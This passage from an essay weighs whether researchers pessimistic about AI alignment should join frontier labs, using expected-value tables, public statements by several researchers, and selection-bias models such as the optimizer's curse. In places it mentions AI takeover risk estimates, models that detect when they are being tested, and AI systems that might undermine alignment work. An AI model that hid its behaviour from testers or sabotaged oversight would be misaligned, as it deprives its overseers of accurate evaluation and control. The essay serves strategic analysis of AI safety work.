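Carlsmith calls the two kinds of work that these cases compare "safety progress" and "capability restraint". Like *Against racing to AGI*, he describes safety as keeping a developer's best system so far (its capability frontier) within the limit of what the developer can build safely (its safety range). Safety progress widens the range, while capability restraint holds the frontier back, through anything from one company delaying a model to a worldwide ban. Developers also need risk evaluation to find out where the range ends.

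He compares the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. An explorer with no lamp can stay safe only for as long as she can stand still.

This is the main reason Carlsmith wants both. Most forms of restraint gain time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. Some proposals, such as an indefinite global pause, need little technical progress soon, but he does not think anyone should "bet the house" on them.

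Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. A large coalition of countries could probably enforce one for a few years by controlling computing power, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. Better algorithms are much harder to control. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow this progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up.

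Ending a halt safely could also be difficult. Before an international body approved a new system, its inspectors would need to study how the system worked. Each country would worry that those inspectors might pass its secrets to a rival, which could then use them in a hidden project.

Carlsmith still thinks that people dismiss international restraint too quickly. Political will could change a great deal as AI transforms people's lives, and countries have made enormous efforts before, as when the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people in the Second World War. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) argues that a government-led strategy may be reasonable in the abstract, but that the US Department of War's conflict with Anthropic raises serious doubts about whether it would work in practice.

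In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a road map for a better outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction. A detailed plan makes a halt easier to carry out if governments want one, but it is only weak evidence that they will want one. The labs' own pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, while Carlsmith is talking about a halt lasting years.

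If a halt lasts only a few years, its value depends heavily on what people do in the meantime. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want to use the time to make humans more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He puts more hope in using AI systems to do alignment research, which requires someone to first learn how to make those systems safe enough to trust with it.

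He therefore disagrees with people who would give up technical research and work only for a ban. He says that strategy would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity survives only if a ban lasts for decades, but he does not think anyone should be that confident. He thinks work on restraint can also happen inside a lab, since a lab can support regulation and share credible evidence of danger. But he is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing such things at great cost to its business.

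Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much the danger depends on political will. There are five plans:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives researchers about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on the problem.
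- Plan D leaves a small team inside a company to do what it can with limited computing power and little support.
- Plan E covers a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but recommends concentrating mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on people at AI companies. This is consistent because a researcher has to consider how far she can change the outcome as well as how good the best outcome would be. If her work shifted 0.001 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A, it would avert about 7 microdooms. Cutting the risk under Plan D by 0.002 percentage points would do more good if Plan D were at least 35% likely to be the plan in force.

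Even the case for delay depends mostly on how fast the risk would fall. Carlsmith considers an idealised halt that governments could start and stop at will. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1% annual chance of some other existential catastrophe. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, each year of waiting prolongs them. Carlsmith calculates that, for someone concerned with humanity's survival, another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone concerned only with the lives of people now alive, the cut would have to be closer to 1 point. He thinks the first few years of a halt would easily achieve this.

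He also discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers only people alive today and usually favours a delay of a few years at most. That conclusion holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the best length of delay depends roughly on how quickly the risk declines.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. This is a reasonable rule because a large risk can be reduced by more, but it fails when extra time wouldn't lower the risk. If the risk is 90% and nothing anyone does will lower it, a delay gives people more years of life but does not improve humanity's odds. If the risk is 15% and falling by two points a year, a delay improves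 those odds a good deal.

### Planning for the hopeful scenarios

A pessimist who expects current methods to fail might still conclude that she should work at a lab. If she is right, she thinks, nothing she does will matter, so she should plan for the unlikely case in which she is wrong. In that case, lab work would do the most good.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a similar attitude, though not lab jobs in particular. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can try to limit the damage, but will almost certainly still lose. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one of them will come, even if this is unlikely. The essay applies this to AI risk. Its author thinks that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate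 to work on one of them while doubting that the others will go right.

Expected-value reasoning supports the idea. If a scenario turns out equally well whichever job she takes, it should not affect her choice, however likely it is. That is why the break-even probability in the example above fell to zero when a halt was impossible.

Yudkowsky had already objected to a cruder version of this reasoning in "Death with Dignity". He agrees that people should try to improve humanity's odds however poor they are, but he rejects acting as though a false but convenient assumption were true. In his experience, people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that if it is true they are doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it isn't. Soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. If there were ever a good argument for staking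 everything on an improbable assumption, he says, a person could use it only once, and people who reason like this usually don't keep track of how many times they have used it.

Suppose the pessimist gives current methods a 20% chance of working. Her plan also requires the lab to act on her findings, rival labs to copy it, and the work to finish in time. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, the whole plan has a 2.5% chance, and she overestimates its value eightfold if she considers only the 20%.

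Lab strategies can have the same weakness. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* says that the safety plan Google published in April 2025 fails if any one of eight conditions fails. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time, and at 80% each, only 17%. The essay calls this the best plan from any frontier company but prefers plans with alternatives at each step. One of Google's conditions does have alternatives. Any of several things would satisfy it, such as aligning the first AI system that helps with the work or finding it easy to spot when that system is misaligned.

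Yudkowsky also thinks that desperate schemes often do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. The risk of doing harm is the most important objection for someone considering a lab job. She can ignore scenarios where her choice makes no difference, but not those where it makes things worse.

A pessimist's full calculation uses the same values as before. She sees a 10% chance that current methods will work and a 20% chance that they will fail but governments could still halt development.

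| Scenario | Probability | Lab work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods succeed | 10% | 50 | 10 |
| They fail, but a halt is feasible | 20% | −40 | 60 |
| They fail, and no halt is feasible | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **−3** | **13** |

If she plans only for the scenario where current methods succeed, she compares 50 microdooms for the lab job with 10 for the outside job and joins the lab. Once she counts the other scenarios, she should turn the lab down, because working there would increase the risk. She could also describe the outside job as playing to an out, in this case a halt, which by her estimates is twice as likely as success with current methods.

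Now suppose she puts the chance of a feasible halt at 2% instead of 20%, and adds the other 18 percentage points to the last scenario. Lab work then averts 4.2 microdooms on average and outside work averts 2.2, so she should join a lab. The advice to plan for a hopeful scenario does favor lab work for someone who thinks a halt is very unlikely.

Even this result is fragile. Commenters under the "outs" essay noted that a Magic player can often identify every card that would save her, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe. Someone who plays only to the outs she can think of may ruin others without noticing. One commenter added that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem. Suppose the last row, now at 88%, contains some outs the pessimist has not thought of, and speeding up a lab makes them slightly less likely. If this harm averages more than about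 2.3 microdooms across that scenario, staying out is again the better choice.

The essay's author accepted that outs are hard to find and admitted knowing of none, but thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than the few who might make dangerous ones. One leading alignment researcher had reported losing motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Motivation is a good reason to keep looking for a plan, but it doesn't make any particular plan more likely to work.

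### Short timelines and joining to find out

*Foundational beliefs* puts short timelines first among the six beliefs on which it bases its strategy. Short timelines favour work with quick results. If powerful AI is two years away, a ten-year programme of theoretical research is unlikely to finish in time, and diplomats have little chance to negotiate a treaty from scratch. But short timelines do not by themselves favour working inside or outside a lab. Work with quick results could mean making the next model safer at a lab, or preparing a halt elsewhere that governments could impose in an emergency.

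A researcher with a high risk estimate does lose more by spending a year finding out which job is better. Carlsmith gave learning as one of his main reasons for joining Anthropic. He had written for years about how AI might go well, and wanted to see what it would be like to put his ideas into practice. He thought the idea that Anthropic was the best place for him was plausible enough to be worth "getting more direct data on".

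Learning is useful only if it can change what a person does next. In the first worked example, the break-even probability was 0.5. If its figures describe five years of work, a researcher who puts the chance that current methods can work at 0.4 should turn down the lab job if her choice is final. But suppose she could spend one year at the lab, form a judgement about current methods, and then choose where to spend the other four.

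| What she does | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| Stays outside | 16 |
| Joins and stays, whatever she learns | 8 |
| Joins, learns the truth, and leaves if the news is bad | 27 |
| Joins, reaches the right judgement 70% of the time, and acts on it | 18 |
| The same, but leaves on bad news only half the time | 13 |

Joining is clearly best if she would have perfect information and would actually leave after bad news. If her judgement after a year is right only 65% of the time, joining is worth no more than staying outside. And if she often finds reasons to stay after bad news, spending the year there is not worthwhile even with fairly good information.

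She may not learn that much from a year inside a lab, since the insiders who spoke to Axios still disagreed. She might also learn a lot without taking the job, by reading the labs' published research or talking to former employees.

Leaving a lab is harder than it sounds from outside. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably give up his salary and see his Anthropic shares lose value. He also agreed with the company in advance that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and said that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted. If he concluded that the job was a mistake, he hoped simply to admit it and leave. He thought that if he did leave, it would most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, rather than because of ethical objections to the company.

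These precautions are sensible, but they don't specify which technical result would count as bad news. A doubtful researcher could write down such a result before she starts, perhaps by naming a kind of hidden misalignment that she expects current methods to remove within a year, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work at a lab. She should also set a date for deciding again, because if each disappointing result lowers her estimate by only a point or two, none will seem like a reason to resign that week.

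## What have researchers who published their risk estimates chosen to do?

If a risk estimate decided where a safety researcher should work, people with similar estimates would mostly make similar choices. Some well-known researchers have published an estimate, or at least a strong warning, along with a decision to take, keep or leave a job. Several did so within a few days in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and their decisions differed sharply.

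An estimate of around 10% is not unusual. Nolan compares the estimate of more than 10% from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Most machine-learning researchers do not work on safety. The heads of AI companies give similar or higher figures. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and now warns about AI from outside the industry, says 10–20%.

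### Staying without a plan for superintelligence

Carlsmith has explained his decision more fully than anyone else. He joined Anthropic to help write the principles for how its Claude models should behave, even though he thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the best available plan was to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem. Developers would be lucky if controlling a superintelligence turned out not to require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, they would need weaker AI systems to make those advances quickly, although people would struggle to check the work and the systems might be trying to undermine it. Thinking this through in detail had made him more pessimistic.

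He did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justified the risk of building it. In his view, the only viable justification was that somebody else might build it otherwise, and the real solution to that problem was to make sure nobody did until the science was much better. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors seemed determined to carry on regardless. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

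Carlsmith's decision to take the job at Anthropic depended on what he could add, and he thought his background suited the work unusually well, while the gloomiest passages in his post are about whether anyone should build superintelligence. One reader commented that the post fully justified not working at Anthropic, yet reached the opposite conclusion. Another came closer to the truth, replying that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were.

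Written principles matter most if alignment is tractable, so this is still a surprising job for a pessimist to choose. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the argument that most of the misalignment risk comes from systems that ignore their principles, but he answers that a system could also cause a catastrophe while obeying them, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. The principles might also make it harder for people to misuse AI to gain power. A double-digit risk estimate is also compatible with alignment being tractable. It could be anything from 10% to 99%, and someone who estimates 20% still gives humanity an 80% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

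The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He later clarified that he considers the risk from current models low, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and eventually produce a superintelligence. This is consistent with his 2025 essay, in which he described current models as fairly well aligned and the harder problem as unsolved.

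His figure is the probability that superintelligence arrives within ten years multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose the figure is exactly 10%. If he were certain that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, he would have to put the chance of it killing everyone at 10%, but if he gave its arrival a 40% chance, he would have to put it at 25%. Two people could therefore publish the same figure and have quite different views about how hard alignment is.

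Hubinger did not explain in his post why he stays. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because that would leave the frontier to whoever worries least. It concludes that Hubinger finds this reasoning good enough to keep working, while Coxon does not. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that Hubinger stays because the plan is missing and he leads the team most responsible for finding it.

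Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team at Anthropic, did say briefly that he works there because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. He gave no probability, but said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He thinks developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that robustly aligns them. He said the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He also signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development.

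### Leaving because of the race

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. Coxon thought that trying to solve alignment at racing speed required "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

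He thought there might be a better one. He wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between US labs on the pace of development more workable, but that preventing a global race might require measures with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon did not accuse the company of breaking its word, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected the pressure to race would eventually force it to do so, and he found models increasingly hard to monitor because they can detect when somebody is testing them. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes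 helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the race.

Coxon's resignation is a poor test of whether beliefs about alignment determine where people work. He gave no probability of his own, and his job was to make models more capable. Pretraining has the most capability spillover of any work discussed so far, and it does little for safety, so a pretraining researcher could probably do more good elsewhere even if alignment were tractable. In the break-even calculation, b would be smaller than o1, and keeping the job would not be the better choice at any value of t. Someone quite optimistic about alignment could therefore have resigned from the same post.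 Coxon's beliefs about alignment might help explain why he left the industry instead of moving to a safety team.

Joe Benton is a better comparison with Hubinger, because he worked on the Anthropic safety team that Hubinger managed. Benton left in late August, before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR, the independent evaluator. Some accounts missed his departure. For example, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, lists Benton among the current Anthropic researchers who confirmed Coxon's warning.

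Benton gave no figure but wrote that the systems AI companies build in the next few years could permanently disempower humanity. Benton also vouched for Hubinger's estimate, noting that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. The two seem to agree that the danger is serious, and Benton does not claim in the post that current methods are bound to fail.

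Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because each stands to lose by falling behind, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. Benton also thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win compared with the much faster pace the companies want. Benton expects the technical tools for this to be feasible, but political will and legal protection are missing. Companies would need that protection because agreeing to restrain themselves together could expose them to action under competition law.

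Benton doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton therefore wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report safety incidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum standards. At METR, Benton hopes to show that such checks are possible.

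Benton and Carlsmith seem to disagree about evidence of danger. Carlsmith thinks a lab can supply credible evidence itself, while Benton puts more weight on evidence that outsiders have checked. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in partly supports both views, since METR's judgement was independent but relied on OpenAI's records. Neither view depends much on the probability of extinction.

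### Joining to oversee the work

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, returned there in an oversight role the day after Coxon resigned. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, appointed him to its board and to the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising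 OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

In November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that labs should stop their work on algorithms immediately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade would be about 1% a year. Hubinger's figure is a lower bound and concerns extinction, which a takeover need not cause, so it is not directly comparable with Christiano's. Still, Christiano's is the most alarming short-term estimate among these cases, and he gave it while helping to oversee a frontier lab.

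Unlike a research job, his role as an overseer does not involve building models, so most of the harm he might do would come from making the company look more trustworthy than it is. He would do the most good if the danger were high and the company's behaviour could still change, so a high risk estimate can be a reason to take such a post.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, makes a more hopeful case for working at a lab. He argues that there is plenty of useful safety work to do, and that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that is competitive at the frontier. His argument is closer to a claim about tractability than the warnings above, since it implies that extra work would make a difference. But he also thinks that outside groups have their own advantages and can have just as much impact. His optimism is therefore a reason to do safety work somewhere, and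 it favours a lab only for people who suit the jobs that only labs can offer. His own choice was also unusual because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder.

### When pessimism changed an institute's work

MIRI's turn from research to policy is the clearest example of pessimism about alignment changing what people do, although MIRI also needed some hope that governments might act. By its 2024 strategy update, it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It kept some research going, but its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

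MIRI, which had always been outside the labs, moved from technical to political work. Benton left a lab but continued to work on the safety of particular AI systems. A researcher who loses faith in current methods therefore has at least two decisions to make, what kind of work to do and who to work for, and the argument about optimists and pessimists tends to merge them.

### Comparing the decisions

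The table covers what each person or organisation said publicly around the time of the decision, and in Christiano's case two months later. A dash means they did not address the point in those statements.

| | Risk estimate | View of alignment | View of slowing development | Role | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future | No adequate plan anywhere | Supports coordinated restraint | Writing Claude's principles | Joined Anthropic |
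| Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | No plan for superintelligence | – | Leading alignment research | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Marks | No figure; possible within a few years | No method is robust | Signed the July letter | Leading a safety team | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Christiano | About 10% for AI takeover in the next year | Not robust enough for superintelligence | Stop work on algorithms now | Overseeing safety | Joined the OpenAI Foundation's board |
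| Coxon | No figure | Nobody understands the systems rigorously enough | Pacing agreements, perhaps a temporary ban | Pretraining | Left the industry |
| Benton | No figure; humanity may not survive | – | Holding today's pace could be a win | Safety research | Left Anthropic for METR |
| MIRI | No figure | Very unlikely to succeed in time | International halt | Research institute | Moved to policy and communications |

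Only three of the seven gave a figure, each for a different event or period, and all three took or kept a role at a lab. The evidence that people with similar estimates make opposite decisions is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from Hubinger's agreement with Coxon's warning and Benton's support for Hubinger's.

The cases are also closely connected. Five of the six individuals work or worked at Anthropic, and three of them wrote in response to Coxon within days. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seemed right to him. All six were explaining themselves to an audience, and people who do that may leave out reasons such as boredom, salary or a difficult colleague. The many researchers who stayed, left or turned down an offer without comment might show a different pattern.

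Within this small group, fear of AI does not separate those who stayed from those who left. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he kept running the company Coxon had left. He proposed pacing development without halting it, while Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. Two people can agree that the danger is serious and disagree about whether more alignment work would reduce it, and neither Coxon nor Amodei gave a probability that it would. So paddo goes too far in concluding that their disagreement was never about the danger, only about who should be in control.

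Nobody in the table gave a value for t, the probability that current methods can succeed. A researcher who says that no plan exists may still think that one can be found. Hubinger might think that another five years of work has a good chance of producing a plan, while someone who had left might think it has almost no chance. The cases count against the idea that a risk estimate decides where somebody works, but they leave open whether tractability does.

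Everyone in the group who addressed the question also favoured some form of slowdown, but they differ on how they expect it to come about. Carlsmith thinks a lab can help bring one about, Benton wants independent checks to create the political will, and MIRI is trying to persuade governments and the public directly.

They agree that labs feel pressure to race, but they disagree more clearly about what follows from it. Carlsmith sees a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, because some developers would continue regardless. Benton thinks the pressure to race is why safety needs outside scrutiny. Coxon thinks accepting the race makes it harder to escape.

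Researchers' roles may explain their choices at least as much. Suppose three people at one lab all put t at 0.4. The first leads an alignment team, with b = 80, c = 20, o1 = 10 and o2 = 20, in invented microdooms as before. Her break-even probability is 0.36, so she should stay. The second is a safety researcher with an offer from an independent evaluator. Her figures are 30, 10, 15 and 30, so her break-even probability is 0.73 and she should take the offer. The third works on pretraining, with figures of 5, 100, 10 and 10, and should leave whatever her value of t. An outsider who saw only their decisions might take the first for an optimist and the other two for pessimists.

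## Can careful reasoning still leave both groups overconfident?

Suppose many researchers have the same skills and job offer, so only their beliefs can lead them to different choices. Those who join a lab and those who stay out will disagree by more than the evidence justifies, even if none of them is biased.

Suppose joining the lab is worth exactly as much as working elsewhere for everyone, so its true relative value is zero. Nobody can observe this value, so each person estimates it. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of them between −1 and +1. Everyone with a positive estimate joins.

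Half of them will join. The joiners' estimates average about +0.8 and the others' about −0.8. A survey would find a gap of 1.6 between the two groups, even though the true value they are all estimating is zero. Each person made an honest estimate and acted on it, but the people who joined the lab were mostly those who had overestimated, while those who had underestimated stayed out.

This is a form of the winner's curse, which economists first studied in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an object is worth, and the highest bidder wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated the object and paid too much. Similarly, a researcher who joins a lab because she values the work highly has probably overestimated it, and one who stays out has probably underestimated it.

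The two groups are equally wrong only because the true value is zero, the point where people switch from one choice to the other. If the true value were higher or lower, one group's error would be larger than the other's.

| True value of joining | Share who join | Joiners' average error | Others' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| +1 | 84% | +0.3 | −1.5 |

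In this model the smaller group is further from the truth, because its members could only have got there by making a large error. If all of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers considered a job with a true value of −1, about 95 of them would still take it, which is close to the 90 or so who work at frontier labs. The match is no evidence that the true value is −1, since the labs also limit how many people they hire. But in the model a lab could fill its safety teams even if joining them were a clear mistake, so full teams are little evidence that joining does good.

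The model also assumes that everyone's errors are independent. Real researchers read many of the same papers, so they share some errors. A shared error moves both groups in the same direction and does not widen the gap between them.

### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

The same problem affects one person comparing several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2.

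With only two options, a lab job and an outside job, the researcher overrates the one she picks by 0.56 on average and underrates the one she rejects by the same amount. She therefore believes she gained about 1.1 by choosing well, when she gained nothing.

The curse is weaker when one option really is much better, because random errors then seldom decide the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their published figures on this effect, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

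Their remedy is to treat an estimate as uncertain and combine it with a prior, which is what a person believed about such options before doing the analysis. In the simplest version, the revised estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average, where α = 1/(1 + (σₑ/σᵥ)²)

Here σₑ is the typical size of the errors, and σᵥ is how much the true values vary from case to case. If the two are equal, α is 0.5, so an estimate of +1.6 with a prior average of zero shrinks to +0.8. In the opening example the true values do not vary, so α is zero, everyone's revised estimate is zero, and the gap between the groups disappears. If a researcher has made this correction properly, the fact that she joined is no reason to lower her estimate again.

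Shrinking an estimate towards zero makes her less confident without changing her decision, since a positive estimate stays positive. But shrinking it towards a prior average other than zero can change her decision. For example, with a prior average of −0.5 and an α of 0.5, she should join only if her first estimate is above +0.5.

It can also change the decision if some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exactly right. The labels on the other nine are very unreliable, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labeled 60 gets fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds. A candidate who has a high but speculative estimate for a lab job should discount it more than a modest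 estimate for a job whose results are easier to predict. The same goes for a pessimist with a high estimate for a campaign to halt AI development.

Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post asked which prior to use, a serious difficulty here. Charities can often learn from the results of similar programmes. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the original result might not replicate. But nobody has a record of earlier attempts to align a superintelligence. An optimist might start from how often engineers eventually solve hard problems, and a pessimist from how often the first version of a new technology fails. Both could apply Smith and Winkler's remedy correctly and still reach very different estimates.

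People also tend not to apply it. In the four studies reported in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they did not realise that they were more likely to choose options they had overestimated, so they were too optimistic about what they chose. This can happen without motivated reasoning, because people overestimate an option before they have a choice to defend.

Looking at past projects may not correct overconfidence. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, models investors who judge a new project by the returns on similar earlier ones. They see returns only for projects that somebody carried out, and the people who invested in those projects often had other favourable information. The record therefore makes such projects look better than they are, and people invest too much. A researcher who judges a doubtful kind of safety project by past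 examples faces the same problem, whether the examples come from a lab or a campaign group, because the projects that looked bad to everybody left no results.

### When people start from different priors

In the models so far, the options have true values and people make random errors about them. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, gets a similar result from people who reason perfectly but start from different priors:

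1. Each person can choose among several actions, and people disagree about how likely each action is to succeed.
2. Each person chooses the action that seems most likely to succeed.
3. People are therefore more likely to choose an action whose chances they rate higher than others do than one whose chances they rate lower.
4. To a typical onlooker, each of them looks overoptimistic about the action they chose.

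Suppose people's probabilities of success for each action are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two actions to choose from, people give their own choice a 67% chance of success on average, while an average onlooker gives it 50%. With nine actions, people's average confidence in their own choice rises to 90%, but the onlooker's stays at 50%.

An optimist about alignment might give safety work at a lab a 60% chance of helping and a campaign for a halt 40%, while a pessimist might give them 30% and 50%. If each chooses the option they rate higher, the optimist joins the lab and the pessimist joins the campaign. The pessimist thinks the optimist's estimate for her own work is twice as high as it should be, and the optimist thinks the pessimist is too hopeful about politics. So someone who is gloomy about alignment can still be overoptimistic about their own work.

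"Overoptimistic" here means only that other people would give the action a lower chance of success. In the winner's curse, a researcher who learns how selection works has a reason to lower her estimate. But in Van den Steen's model, she can fully understand how selection works and still think the other person started from the wrong prior, so she has a reason to change her mind only if she accepts that her own prior might be wrong.

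The same mechanism makes it harder to learn from results. In *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen shows why people with different priors tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck, and why two people's estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%. Suppose a lab pauses training. Its safety staff might give their internal warnings 70% of the credit, while campaigners give public pressure 60%. If the lab later releases a dangerous model, the staff can blame the lab's competitors and the campaigners can blame its lobbyists. Neither group then has much reason to reconsider its strategy.

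More evidence may not help either. Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, shows that people who try to weigh information correctly give too much weight to sources whose precision they overestimate and too little to sources whose precision they underestimate. As a result, they overestimate how precise their conclusions are, and this tends to get worse as they collect more data. A lab researcher who overrates experiments on current models could therefore become more sure of herself with each new experiment, as could a theorist who overrates abstract arguments with each new argument.

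### Founding a lab and taking a job

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each carry out a project alone. Each person estimates the project's value, and their errors are independent. A harmful project goes ahead if even one of them fails to recognise the harm.

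If the true value is −1 and the errors are the same as before, one person has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one member of a group does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The most optimistic member determines whether anyone goes ahead, even though the group's average judgement may be very accurate.

This applies more to founding a frontier lab than to taking a job at one. If ten groups consider starting a lab and nine decide that another competitor would make the race more dangerous, the tenth can still start one. A single recruit usually has a much smaller effect, and the total effect of recruits depends on how many people join. The main exception is someone whose rare skill lets a lab do what it otherwise could not.

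One of the paper's historical examples resembles the argument for founding a lab to get ahead of less careful rivals. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on such a bomb, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

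The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block a project. If a halt required five developers to cooperate, and each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would refuse.

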